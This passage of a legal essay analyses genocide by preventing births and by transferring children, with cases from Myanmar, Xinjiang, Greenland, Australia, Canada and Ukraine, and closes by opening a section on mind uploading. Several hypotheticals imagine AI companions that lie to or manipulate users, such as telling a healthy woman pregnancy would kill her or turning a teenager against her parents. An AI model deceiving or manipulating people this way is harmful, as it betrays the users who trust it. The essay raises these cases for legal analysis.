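Preventing births as a side effect does not meet the first requirement. If a chemical plant's waste makes local people infertile and the owners only wanted to save money on filters, they may be guilty of serious crimes, but they did not intend to prevent births.

In other respects, the clause requires less than the one on conditions of life. Schabas, quoted by Case Matrix Network, points out that the measures need not be "calculated" to destroy the group and can be a minor part of a wider genocidal plan. Preventing only some births is enough, so a limit of two children per couple can qualify. Under the ICC's guide, the measures need to affect only one person.

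Births do not have to fall for officials to commit the listed act. Schabas writes of measures to prevent births that "it need not be proven that they have actually succeeded". If officials sterilise 400 women from a minority of 90,000, they have committed the act even if other families in the minority have enough extra babies that year to keep total births unchanged. Birth statistics are useful mainly as evidence of what officials did and why.

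### "Within the group"

Preventing births can be genocide only if the children would have belonged to the group. This condition is usually simple to apply, but forced pregnancy is a difficult case because it leads to a birth. The Akayesu judges considered societies in which a child belongs to its father's group. If a man from another group rapes a woman there to make her bear his child, the child will not belong to her group. The judges thought such a rape could therefore be a measure intended to prevent births within her group.

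In *Forced Pregnancy and the Perpetrator's Theory of Descent*, Johari (2026) objects that this makes the law depend on kinship customs. In a society where children belong to the mother's group, the same rape with the same motive would add a member to the victim's group. The Akayesu judgment describes how killers in Rwanda murdered pregnant Hutu women because the fathers of their unborn children were Tutsi. The belief that children belong to the father's group could therefore lead one perpetrator to cause a pregnancy and another to end one.

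Johari notes that two later chambers at the Rwanda tribunal repeated the list of measures without the example. However, the chamber in Kayishema's case had agreed with the Akayesu explanation as a whole. Johari would treat forced pregnancy as a violation of the woman's autonomy and have it prosecuted as serious harm or as a crime against humanity.

That seems right for most cases. But Johari goes too far in arguing that forced pregnancy can prevent births within a group only where descent runs through the father. Whichever group the baby belongs to, soldiers who hold a woman captive through a forced pregnancy prevent her from having a child with her husband during that time, and injury or trauma may stop her from having one later.

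### The cases before 2026

In 1947 and 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried officials of the SS race and settlement offices. One of them, Ulrich Greifelt, ran the office in charge of Himmler's Germanisation programme and had signed several decrees sharply restricting marriages, mainly in Poland. The tribunal held him responsible for "hampering the reproduction of enemy nationals", as quoted by Case Matrix Network.

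A marriage ban prevents births only where people rarely have children outside marriage, so a court has to consider what the officials expected their ban to achieve.

Prosecutors at the Yugoslav and Rwanda tribunals charged nobody under the births clause, and before 2026 the ICJ had twice rejected claims based on it. In 2007 Bosnia argued that rape had left women infertile, that sexual violence had prevented men from fathering children, and that husbands might reject women who had been raped. The court found too little evidence for each claim, as Vitug explains in *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

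In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the ICJ accepted that rape can fall under the clause if it affects the victims' capacity to have children, and said judges must consider how systematic the violence was. Croatia lost because it had not shown that the perpetrators committed the rapes to prevent births.

The court's reference to capacity can be reconciled with the rule that births need not fall. Rape can harm a victim terribly without affecting whether she has children, so a court needs some link to reproduction before it can call rape a birth-prevention measure. Sterilisation has that link by its nature. The court does not need proof that births fell in either case.

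### The first finding by an international court

According to *Genocide by Preventing Births* (Radhakrishnan and Grey, 2026), the judgment against Myanmar of 19 November 2026 was the first in which an international court found genocide through preventing births.

From the 1990s, Rohingya in northern Rakhine State needed official permission to marry. A 2005 local order limited couples in one township to two children, and people who married or had children without permission risked prison. Officials often left the extra children off a family's household list, which made it hard for them to go to school or travel. In 2015 Myanmar passed a law allowing authorities in designated areas to require three years between births.

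The Gambia told the court that these rules belonged to a wider system of laws, official procedures and coercion, designed to shrink Rakhine's Rohingya population and eventually end it. According to Vitug, its lawyers also argued that soldiers deliberately targeted women and girls of reproductive age, including pregnant women, for sexual violence in 2017, causing miscarriages, infertility and trauma. Many survivors found it hard to resume sexual relations or feared that no one would marry them.

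Myanmar's lawyers conceded it was difficult to rule out "incidents of serious sexual assault" but denied there was reliable evidence of widespread attacks. They said investigations were moving slowly because victims had not complained. This was a weak excuse, since most of the victims had fled to another country.

The International Court of Justice described the history of the restrictions on marriages, births and birth certificates in paragraphs 143 to 147 of its judgment. It considered the births clause in paragraphs 357 to 372 and found that the security forces had committed the act that clause lists. O'Brien sees the judgment as taking a broader view of genocide than the court's earlier cases, with less focus on killing.

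The restrictions fit the clause more easily than the rapes do, because the only possible purpose of a two-child limit is to prevent births. Johari had contrasted the restrictions with forced pregnancy for this reason three months before the judgment. A UN fact-finding mission had already treated the marriage permits and the limits on the number and spacing of children as genocidal acts. Opinio Juris' *Reproductive Violence Against the Rohingya* (2024) added the separation of men from women as a third method.

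But the restrictions are weaker evidence of an intent to destroy. A couple needs slightly more than two children to replace itself, so a strictly enforced limit of two would shrink a group, but only over many generations. A government might also set such a limit because it fears a minority's growth and wants to keep the group small. The rapes are less clearly aimed at preventing births, but they come much closer to showing an intent to destroy, since soldiers committed them during the same operations in which they shot villagers and burned their homes.

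The ICJ found that Myanmar committed genocide in 2017, more than a decade after the two-child order. A prosecutor who relied on the order alone would have to prove that the officials who issued or enforced it already intended to destroy the Rohingya.

The six dissenting judges' doubts about intent apply to every listed act, including preventing births. They offered two alternative explanations. Displacement could partly explain the birth rules, since people have a strong reason to leave a state that forbids them to marry or have children. Collective punishment for the attacks of 2016 and 2017 explains the violence of those years, but it cannot explain an order from 2005, before the attacks happened.

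### The Uyghur Tribunal

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in north-western China. In December 2021 a private body in London, the Uyghur Tribunal, concluded that China was committing genocide against them solely by preventing births. Its chair was Geoffrey Nice, a British lawyer who had led the prosecution of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. The tribunal had no legal powers, and China refused to take part.

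Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, according to official Chinese figures. These figures cover the whole region, including the Han, who make up about two in five residents. Witnesses described forced sterilisations, abortions and insertions of contraceptive coils, and leaked records from one county show that officials detained people for having too many children. The German researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that the measures could prevent 2.6 to 4.5 million births in southern Xinjiang by 2040.

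China replied that the Uyghur population had grown from 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020, faster than the Han population nationally. It attributed the lower birth rate to later marriage, economic development and the decline of religious extremism. It also said that in 2017 it began applying the same limits to every ethnic group in the region, after decades of allowing minorities more children.

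The population figures are a weak defence, because most of the decade came before the rules tightened, and a young population keeps growing for years after its birth rate falls. Later marriage and development do lower fertility, but they rarely halve a birth rate in two years. The argument about equal limits is better, because if officials had enforced the same limits on everyone, it would be harder to show that they were targeting the Uyghurs as a group. But the evidence of detention and coercion suggests that officials did not enforce the limits equally.

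The evidence that China coerced women into having fewer children is strong. Opinio Juris' *A Slow Death* (2022) argues that China's policies meet the definition of the act of preventing births, but that intent to destroy is "practically impossible" to determine, partly because the government keeps sensitive discussions private.

On intent, the tribunal reasoned that the policies will make future generations of Uyghurs smaller than they would otherwise have been, and that this will destroy the group in part. By that argument, almost any coercive limit on a group's births would be genocide, including the one-child policy, because every such limit is meant to make the next generation smaller than it would otherwise be. A court should compare the group's future with its present size or its ability to survive, rather than with a larger population that might have existed.

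The tribunal may still have reached the right result. A government that wanted to reduce the Uyghurs to a fraction of their present number would intend to destroy a substantial part of them, even if it killed no one. But the tribunal needed stronger evidence that China sought such a reduction, rather than slower population growth or a larger Han share of the region. The UN human rights office was more cautious in August 2022. It found credible indications of coercive birth control and said that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, but did not mention genocide.

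### The fertility clinic in Gaza

The UN Commission of Inquiry based its 2025 genocide finding against Israel on four clauses, including the births clause. For that clause, it relied mainly on a December 2023 attack on the Al-Basma clinic, the largest fertility centre in Gaza. The explosion blew the lids off tanks of liquid nitrogen, and the loss of cooling destroyed about 4,000 embryos and 1,000 samples of sperm and unfertilised eggs. For some couples, these were their last chance to have a child. The commission concluded that an Israeli tank had probably fired the shell, found no sign of military use of the building, and inferred that the attack was intended to prevent Palestinian births. Israel rejects the whole report.

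The clause covers harm like the loss of the embryos, even though most births in Gaza never depended on the clinic. The purpose of the attack is harder to prove. To show that the shell was a measure intended to prevent births, a court would need evidence that whoever ordered the attack knew what the building was and fired for that reason. A tank crew might have hit it by mistake or because they thought they saw a fighter. A single shell is much weaker evidence of purpose than a rule that officials apply to thousands of couples for years.

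### How quickly low fertility would shrink humanity

Most people who are having fewer children are doing so without coercion. According to the UN's 2024 projections, women now have about 2.2 children each on average, compared with about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries are below about 2.1, the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and has recovered only slightly since. The UN still expects the world's population to grow to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s before it starts to fall.

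The long-run effect depends on how many daughters each woman has. About 48.8 per cent of babies are girls, so if every woman has one child, 100 women have about 49 daughters, and each generation is a little under half the size of the last. After *n* generations, eight billion people become 8,000,000,000 × 0.488ⁿ, which is about 3.9 billion after one generation, 221 million after five and 6 million after ten. The total falls below one million in the thirteenth generation.

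| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Generations until fewer than one million | Years, at 30 per generation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6 | 78% | 37 | 1,110 |
| 1.0 | 49% | 13 | 390 |
| 0.75 | 37% | 9 | 270 |

This simple calculation is not a forecast. It ignores early deaths and the overlap between generations, and it assumes that fertility stays the same for centuries and is the same for everyone. The Amish in the United States and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have about six children per woman, and if their descendants kept even half that rate, their numbers would grow while others shrank. Low fertility is therefore more likely to end some groups than humanity as a whole. A people of 5,000 with one child per woman would fall below 100 in six generations.

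### Whether AI companions reduce births

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. They might lower fertility if they replaced relationships that would have led to children. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, nearly three-quarters of US teenagers had used one at least once.

The evidence about chatbots' effects is weak. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked nearly 1,000 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Four weeks is also too short to show whether chatbot use delays marriage or leads people to have fewer children.

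AI companions cannot explain most of the decline in fertility so far. South Korea's fertility fell below one child per woman in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Rising housing costs, longer education and changing ideas about marriage are more plausible causes. AI could also raise fertility, for example by helping shy people practise conversation or by reducing the work of raising a child. Nobody has yet measured an effect in either direction.

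### Five ways a group could stop having children

Suppose 40,000 members of an ethnic minority live on an island, and within twenty years they almost stop having children. The outcome is biological destruction whatever the cause, but whether it is legally genocide depends on why the births stopped.

In the first version, the islanders choose to have few children. They have interesting lives, housing is expensive, and few of them want the work of bringing up a child. This is not genocide, because nobody has imposed measures to prevent births. The government might have prevented the decline by building cheaper homes, but failing to encourage births is different from preventing them.

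In the second, the islanders spend their evenings with AI companions and stop looking for partners. If the company only wants subscriptions, it has neither imposed a measure nor sought to prevent births. It may know from its own research that its customers have fewer children, but knowing this does not meet the purpose standard that most judges apply.

The harder case is a government that wants the minority to disappear and gives the islanders free companions trained to talk them out of having children. The government intends to destroy the group and prevent births, but coercion may be missing. The Akayesu judges accepted that measures can be mental, but their examples were threats and trauma, which leave people less free to choose. A companion that gives honest reasons for staying childless is closer to a persuasive book. A companion that tells a healthy woman that pregnancy would kill her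 is different, because her decision then rests on a lie meant to stop her from having children. A court could reasonably call that imposing a measure to prevent births.

Much of what AI companions could do falls between argument and fraud. A companion might flatter its user for years, hint that her friends are selfish, and act hurt whenever she mentions a date. If she were a lonely nineteen-year-old who relied on it for nearly all her company, this could put more pressure on her than many threats would. No court has decided whether such manipulation is coercive enough for the births clause to apply. If courts required force or threats, a government could openly aim to end a people and still escape the clause by relying on manipulation alone.

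In the third version, the government pays islanders to be sterilised. Indian states have for decades paid people small sums to have the operation, and such payments are not coercive in themselves. Someone with a steady job is free to refuse a payment of two months' wages, but offering the same amount to someone who cannot feed her family is much more troubling. If the government stops the minority's food rations and then offers them back in return for sterilisation, it has imposed the operation, because it created the need that makes people accept.

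In the fourth version, a health service secretly adds a contraceptive to the minority's vitamin pills, or doctors fit coils during other procedures without telling the patients. This is a clear case of imposing a measure because the people affected have not consented, even though nobody uses force or threats.

In the 1960s and 1970s, doctors working for the Danish authorities fitted thousands of women and girls in Greenland with contraceptive coils, many without their knowledge or consent. The birth rate fell by about half. Denmark apologised in 2025. Lekvall (2025) concludes that the campaign may constitute genocide but more investigation is needed. She also argues that lawyers too often treat genocide as a short burst of mass murder by a violent dictatorship, and so overlook what happens to indigenous peoples.

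The argument for treating the Greenland campaign as a listed act seems strong, but it is less certain that Danish officials intended to destroy the group. They worried that rapid population growth would strain housing, schools and health care. If they wanted fewer Greenlanders because services were expensive, they might still have wanted the Greenlanders to survive as a people. Their records would be better evidence of intent than the birth rate. For example, the records might show that an official set a target far below what the population needed to replace itself.

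In the last version, ministers ban the minority from having children and order abortions for women who become pregnant. If they want the minority to die out, this is genocide. Eichmann's case suggests that the act is complete once they give the orders, even if midwives hide the pregnancies and a thousand babies are born the next year. But if the island is running out of water and the ministers ban all its inhabitants from having children for three years, they have imposed a measure intended to prevent births without intending to destroy a group. The ban would violate human rights, but it would not be genocide.

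### Low birth rates and "white genocide"

Some white nationalists claim that low birth rates, mixed marriages and immigration amount to a "white genocide", often one planned in secret. A related theory, the "great replacement", takes its name from a 2011 book by the French writer Renaud Camus. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used that name for his manifesto, which began with a complaint about birth rates.

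White people could count as a racial group under the Convention, but the claim fails because nobody is imposing a measure that prevents them from having children. Legal contraception and abortion let people decide for themselves. Marrying someone of another race is also a choice, and a state that banned such marriages would be restricting whom people may have children with.

Immigration does not prevent births among the people who already live in a country. It can reduce a group's share of the population, but the Convention protects the group's existence, not its share. Suppose 60 million of a country's 70 million inhabitants are white, and ten million people of other races arrive. The white share falls from 86 to 75 per cent, but there are as many white people as before, and they can still have as many children.

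The claim also lacks evidence of intent. Governments usually admit immigrants because they want workers, taxpayers or students, or because they have agreed to shelter refugees. These reasons are enough to explain immigration policy, so a court could not infer an intent to destroy white people from it.

Settling newcomers on a group's land can be evidence of genocide when somebody has killed or expelled the people who lived there, as in Myanmar. Low birth rates can also be evidence, as in Xinjiang, where witnesses described forced sterilisation and officials detained people for having children. Without such acts, a falling birth rate or a growing number of immigrants shows only that a population is changing.

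## Is taking a group's children, or assimilating the group, genocide?

A people can have plenty of children and still die out if outsiders take them and raise them as their own. Article II(e), the child-transfer clause, covers this. Child transfer is the only listed act that can end a group whose members all stay alive, healthy and able to have families.

Judges have rarely had to interpret the clause. Bosnia argued that Serb forces had raped Muslim women to make them bear Serb children, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found no proof of an aim to transfer children to another group. In the case against Myanmar, the ICJ examined only the other four acts.

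The closest precedent predates the Convention. An American tribunal held the SS official Ulrich Greifelt responsible for restricting marriages in Poland. It also tried him for a programme that took children who looked German from occupied countries and gave them to German families. The prosecutor told the judges that they would hear how well the children had lived, but that it is "no defense for a kidnapper to say he treated his victim well", according to Opinio Juris' *Lemkin and the Origins of Article 2(e)* (2023). The article counts the verdicts as the first genocide convictions under international law, although the formal charges were war crimes and crimes against humanity.

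### Children, force and transfer

The Convention doesn't define a child. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* sets the age limit at 18, and transferring one child can be enough if the transfer is part of a wider pattern. The accused must have known, or should have known, that the person was under 18, whereas most ICC crimes require actual knowledge of such facts. A commentator quoted by Case Matrix Network says states relaxed the rule here so that people who carry out transfers would have to check whether they are moving children.

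As with displacement, "forcibly" covers more than physical force, and the coercion can be directed at "another person" rather than the child. This matters because small children often go quietly with a stranger. If a mother hands over her son because an official threatens to cut off her food rations, the official has forcibly transferred the boy, even if the boy goes willingly. In 1998 the judges in Akayesu's case likewise held that the clause covers threats or trauma that lead to a transfer.

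The ICC's guide doesn't mention deception, but its list of coercive methods is open-ended. If officials promise parents that their children will be back from a summer camp in three weeks and then put them up for adoption, the parents have agreed only to the camp, and a court could reasonably treat the deception as force.

The guide also does not define "transferred". The word presumably refers to a change in who cares for and raises a child, since a school trip abroad would not count. The change need not be permanent, but a short stay is weak evidence of intent to destroy the group. Ordinary child protection can also involve a forcible transfer, as when a judge takes a beaten girl from her parents and places her with foster parents of another ethnicity. This is not genocide, because the judge wants to protect the girl and does not intend to destroy her group.

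### What "another group" means

Case Matrix Network points out that, on a strict interpretation, the clause would not cover moving children into the general population, because they would not be joining any particular group. On that reading, giving 600 children to one neighbouring tribe would be a listed act, but scattering them across a large, mixed city would not, even though their own people would lose them in both cases.

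A general population is also less neutral than the strict interpretation implies. Most countries have a dominant nation or ethnic group, and a child who grows up with one of its families, speaking its language, usually becomes a member. A court could therefore stay close to the text and still treat most such placements as transfers to the dominant group. The strict interpretation would then matter mainly for children who grow up in institutions and never join a family or community.

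### Cultural exception or biological destruction

The Secretariat first listed child transfer as cultural genocide, and it stayed in the Convention after the votes of 1948. It may therefore be the one cultural act that the Convention punishes. The International Law Commission, however, classed it as biological genocide, like sterilisation. Just Security notes that even Schabas, who generally reads the Convention narrowly, takes the same view.

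If the child-transfer clause is a cultural exception, the narrow reading of "destroy" is hard to defend. An official who takes children to assimilate them wants them to live and have families. If "destroy" means only physical or biological destruction, he lacks the required intent, and the clause covers almost nobody. To avoid that result, a court would have to accept that dissolving a group can be destroying it. It would then be hard to explain why the same aim doesn't count when someone kills to achieve it. *Other Peoples’ Children* (2009), a law review article on the clause, uses the cultural effects of child transfers to challenge the limit to physical and biological destruction.

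If child transfer counts as biological destruction, "destroy" can keep its narrow meaning, but "biological" has to refer to how a group gains its next generation, not just to whether its members can have babies. Taking children shrinks a group as much as preventing the same share of its births. If a group has just enough children to replace itself and loses a third of them in every generation, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and after five generations the group is at 13 per cent of its original size. The ICJ took a similar view of the child-transfer clause in 2015.

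The biological answer seems better, since it fits the speeches of 1948 and lets "destroy" have one meaning throughout Article II. But it implies that a government that tries to end a people by raising all its children as members of the majority intends to destroy that people in the legal sense, and cannot defend itself by saying it only wanted assimilation.

### Australia's stolen generations

A national inquiry estimated that from about 1910 to 1970, Australian officials and missionaries took between one in ten and one in three Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families. Its 1997 report, *Bringing Them Home*, concluded that the removals were genocide because a main aim was to absorb the children into non-Indigenous society so that Indigenous people would disappear as distinct groups. The report considered the removals genocide even if officials also had other motives.

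The New South Wales board in charge of Aboriginal affairs wrote that separating children from camp life "must eventually solve the Aboriginal problem". Its forms had a space for the reason for taking a child, and most of the entries the historian Peter Read found were "For being Aboriginal", according to a passage by Colin Tatz that Case Matrix Network reproduces. But the board also wrote that leaving children on the reserves would be an injustice to them, and some officials probably believed it.

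In July 1997, two months after the report appeared, the High Court of Australia decided *Kruger v. Commonwealth*. Alec Kruger and other Aboriginal people from the Northern Territory argued that a 1918 ordinance was invalid, partly because it authorised genocide. The ordinance let an official called the Chief Protector take Aboriginal people into custody if he thought this necessary or desirable in their own interests. Kruger and the other plaintiffs lost. The judges held that a power to act in people's interests did not authorise anyone to destroy them as a group.

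The inquiry considered what officials across Australia had done and why, while the court considered what one ordinance permitted. If a protector had used his power under the ordinance to try to end a people, he would have exceeded that power, but the ordinance would still have been valid.

The court's reasoning is therefore sound, but it doesn't settle whether the removals were genocide. Many officials thought that ceasing to be Aboriginal was in a child's interests, so they could follow the ordinance and still hope that the child's people would disappear. *Other Peoples’ Children* argues that kind motives towards individual children do not excuse genocidal transfers, and the prosecutor in Greifelt's case had made much the same point.

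But the inquiry's conclusion is too broad, because each state had its own laws and policy changed over sixty years. A. O. Neville, who ran Aboriginal affairs in Western Australia, asked a conference in 1937 whether Australia should merge Aboriginal people into the white community and eventually forget that they had existed. A welfare officer who removed a neglected child in 1965 may have had no such plan. A court would have to examine the aims of particular officials, and the evidence against Neville is much stronger than against many others.

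### Canada's residential schools

Canada placed about 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children in residential schools, which churches ran for most of the system's history. In 1920 the government gained the power to make attendance compulsory and to prosecute parents who resisted. That year Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge, said he wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had been absorbed into the body politic.

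In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the residential school system a central part of a policy of "cultural genocide", which it defined as destroying the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. This finding did not amount to a charge under Article II, because the commission could not conduct a legal process and the Convention does not include cultural genocide. In 2019 the National Inquiry into Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women and Girls found that Canada's treatment of Indigenous peoples, including the schools, was genocide, without the qualifier "cultural". It argued that a state can commit genocide slowly, through many policies and failures to act. In 2022 the House of Commons unanimously asked the government to recognise what happened in the schools as genocide.

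The schools meet several elements of the child-transfer clause. The pupils were children, the law compelled many of them to attend, and the churches were religious groups that wanted to convert them. It is harder to show that the pupils were "transferred", because many went home in the summer and returned to their communities as teenagers. A prosecutor could reply that the children spent most of the year under the control of people who punished them for speaking their own languages.

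From the 1950s to the 1980s, in what is known as the Sixties Scoop, Canadian social workers also placed thousands of Indigenous children with mostly non-Indigenous families. These adoptions were more clearly transfers than the schools were, because the children were supposed to stay with their new families. But the evidence of intent is weaker than for the schools, because the agencies usually justified each removal by citing conditions in the home. They often mistook poverty for neglect, which was unjust but does not by itself show an intent to destroy the group.

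Many pupils also died. In 1907 Peter Bryce, a government doctor, reported that about a quarter of the pupils who had attended 15 schools were dead, many from tuberculosis. The government failed to carry out most of his recommendations. These facts might support a claim under the conditions-of-life clause, but a court would have to decide whether officials wanted the children to die or were unwilling to pay for healthier buildings.

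### Ukrainian children taken to Russia

Ukraine has identified about 20,000 children whom it says Russia has deported or forcibly transferred since the invasion of February 2022. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had verified 1,205 cases by March 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). Four-fifths of the children in the cases the Commission investigated had not returned, according to Arab News' *Russia committed ‘crimes against humanity’ in deporting Ukrainian children* (2026).

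In March 2023 the ICC issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin and his commissioner for children's rights, Maria Lvova-Belova, alleging the war crimes of unlawful deportation and transfer of children. The ICC cannot try people in their absence, so the cases have not moved forward. But the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Brick by Brick* (2026) reports that Ukraine's human rights commissioner said it became easier to bring children home after the warrants.

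Other bodies have since made findings about Russia:

- In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found extensive evidence of measures that Russia had adopted to enable the forced transfer of children.
- In March 2026 the UN commission concluded that Russian authorities had committed crimes against humanity through deportation, forcible transfer and enforced disappearance, as UN Ukraine's *UN Commission concludes that deportation and forcible transfer of Ukrainian children* (2026) sets out.
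- In a case about ten children from Crimea, the European court held Russia responsible for their disappearance. It found that the authorities had hidden data about the children, arranged adoptions after changing their citizenship, and moved at least four to Russia, according to Euronews' *ECHR rules Russia responsible for disappearance of 10 Ukrainian children from Crimea* (2026).

None of these is a finding of genocide, and the European court applies a human rights treaty, not the Genocide Convention. Kateryna Rashevska, a Ukrainian lawyer, thinks the evidence for genocide is already sufficient and only the will is missing. She describes in an interview, *Russia is funneling the Ukrainian children it abducts into military camps* (Shandra, 2026), how a child can pass from an orphanage in occupied territory to a Russian foster family, a re-education camp and finally the army.

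The listed act seems easy to prove, because military occupation is a coercive environment and children who receive Russian citizenship and Russian parents have moved to another national group. Russia says it evacuated the children from danger, but it cannot easily rely on danger caused by a war it started. Evacuation also doesn't explain hiding children's records from their relatives.

Intent is harder to prove. Even 20,000 children would be less than 0.3 per cent of the roughly 7.5 million who lived in Ukraine before the invasion. Such a small share makes intent harder to infer from the transfers alone, though it doesn't rule out genocide, because the accused may have wanted to take many more. Russia might also want future soldiers, a larger population or propaganda about rescued orphans. Rashevska's account of military training partly supports the first explanation. The strongest evidence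 of intent would combine the adoptions and hidden records with statements by Russian leaders that Ukrainians are not a separate people. Prosecutors can charge war crimes instead, which don't require proof of intent to destroy the group.

### Why voluntary assimilation is not genocide

In the late seventeenth century, tens of thousands of French Protestants (Huguenots) fled to England. Their descendants gradually stopped speaking French, joined English churches and married their neighbours, and within a few generations most of them were English. This assimilation ended a distinct community, but it was not genocide.

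None of the listed acts covers an adult who assimilates by choice. A woman who takes up the majority's language and religion has not been killed, and if she is content, nobody has caused her serious harm. She has what she needs to live, and nobody stops her having children. If she brings them up in the majority's culture, she has not transferred them, because she is still their mother. Even the wide reading of "destroy" would require a listed act.

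The same is true of much pressure to assimilate. A government that gives state jobs only to people who speak the majority's language has not committed a listed act, even if it openly hopes the minority will vanish within fifty years.

Human rights law covers some of what the Genocide Convention leaves out. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture, practise their religion and use their language. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which isn't a binding treaty, adds a right not to suffer forced assimilation. States removed a reference to "cultural genocide" from an earlier draft. The declaration keeps the Convention's distinction between taking children and assimilation by mentioning the forcible removal of children alongside genocide and putting forced assimilation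 in a separate article.

### Children raised by AI

No court has considered how the child-transfer clause would apply to children raised by AI systems. Consider a hypothetical mountain people of 6,000, with its own language and 1,500 children. The parents buy AI tutors because the village schools are poor. The tutors are patient and funny, and by age ten most of the children talk to them more than to anyone else. At eighteen, many feel closer to the tutors than to their grandparents, and some say they belong with the machines. Few of them use their parents' language, and the group may not outlast this generation.

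This isn't genocide, because nobody transferred the children. They lived at home with their parents, who could have switched the tutors off. The parents chose how to raise their own children, much as the Huguenots did. The company that sold the tutors wanted customers and didn't care whether the group survived.

Now suppose the government closes the village schools and sends every child over five to an AI-run boarding school. The tutors use only the majority's language, and visits home stop after the first year. Older pupils go to live with families from the majority. In a memo, the minister looks forward to the day when nobody remembers the mountain people. This meets every element of the clause, and using AI makes no legal difference. The AI tutors are the staff, as priests and nuns were in Canada, and the majority is the group that receives the children. AI might make such a policy easier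 to carry out, since the government would need far fewer willing teachers.

The difficult case is a school that never sends the children to human families. The tutors bring them up among machines and teach them to think of AI systems as their people. The government has used force, taken the children from their parents and aimed to end the group, but it is uncertain whether the children have gone to "another group".

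The wording gives a prosecutor some support for counting AI systems as the group that receives the children. The Secretariat's 1947 draft, as quoted in *Forcible Transfer*, referred to "another human group", and the final text has only "another group". But the missing word is weak evidence, because nobody in 1948 was thinking of machines. The judges in Akayesu's case described an ethnic group as one whose members share a language or culture. Taken literally, that description could fit AI systems trained on the same writing. However, these systems have no ancestry or nationality, and an owner can quickly copy, merge or erase them, so it's hard to identify the group's members. A religious group would be easier to identify if human believers formed a community around an AI and took the children in, because the believers would be the group.

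A better argument is that the clause protects the group that loses its children, and the mountain people lose theirs whoever receives them. It would be strange if a minister could escape the clause by giving the children to machines instead of neighbours. But criminal judges have to interpret offences strictly, so an ICC chamber should probably acquit the minister under this clause. The ICJ could more easily find that the state had breached the Convention. Prosecutors could still charge persecution, or rely on the clause on serious harm because families were separated.

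The answer could change after a generation. The school's first pupils would have grown up with a common language and customs and a strong sense of belonging together, and might become an ethnic group. If the government then gave them the next set of children to look after, it would be transferring those children to another human group.

Force might be hard to recognise, because an AI carer would rarely need to lock a child in. The slow manipulation that could be used to persuade an adult not to have children could also work on a child. If an AI companion told a thirteen-year-old for years that her parents didn't understand her, she might leave for the boarding school and insist that it was her own idea. Her agreement should count for much less than an adult's.

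In such a case, a court could ask whether the child's parents can get her back. If they can cancel the service and collect her that evening, even if she is angry about it, she has hardly been transferred by force. If the operator gives her a new name and hides where she lives, its conduct resembles what the European court found in the Crimean case, and her apparent willingness to stay would be a weak defence.

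## Would uploading people or merging them with machines be killing or serious harm?

Children raised by machines are still human beings, but under absorption people become digital themselves, most likely through mind uploading. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an uploaded person survives. A court would face the narrower question of whether somebody caused a death in the legal sense.

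### How uploading might work

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the best-known proposal for uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that simulates that layer. The patient presses a button to switch the simulation in and out, checking that nothing feels different. The surgeon then connects the simulation permanently, removes the cells it has replaced and moves to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws its hand, the abandoned body "goes into spasms and dies", and the patient wakes up in a new one.

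The philosopher David Chalmers covers a wider range of methods. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three:

- **Destructive uploading:** technicians freeze the brain, examine it slice by slice, record its neurons and their connections, and build a computer model from the records.
- **Gradual uploading:** tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and take their places one at a time, until no biological neurons are left.
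- **Nondestructive uploading:** a scanner records the brain without damaging it, so the person goes home while a copy runs on a computer.

Nobody has uploaded a human yet. Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing power in a little over twenty years, but the main obstacle now is a lack of data about brains. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. According to their key findings (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025), no one has recorded an animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. They think researchers could faithfully model the brain of a fruit fly or a small fish within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation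 a few decades away. AI may shorten the wait, but researchers would still have to measure real brains.

### Killing under Article II(a)

To prove killing, prosecutors must show that a member of the group died and that the accused caused the death and meant to. One victim can be enough. A judgment that Case Matrix Network reproduces applies the same requirements to killing as to murder and doesn't require a count of the dead. The ICC's requirement of a wider pattern also applies to killing.

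An act can count as killing whatever method is used. The International Criminal Court's guide treats "killed" as interchangeable with "caused death". In the Myanmar case, according to deHahn, the killings included knife attacks and burning people in their houses. A laboratory scan that caused death could also count.

The English text of the Convention says "killing", which could include an accident, while the French says *meurtre*, or murder. Case Matrix Network explains that the judges in Akayesu's case preferred the French word because it requires an intention to cause death. In *Application of Genocide Convention* (2015), the *Croatia v. Serbia* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that both words mean intentional killing. A clinic whose faulty scanner electrocutes a patient has therefore not committed the listed act. Under the ICC's statute, however, a person also intends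 a result if he knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A technician who slices up a living patient's brain knows that the patient's body will die, and so intends that death under the statute.

### When a person is legally dead

The Convention doesn't define death, so a court would probably look to national law and medicine. Under California's statute, which resembles those of most American states, a person is dead after the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or the irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

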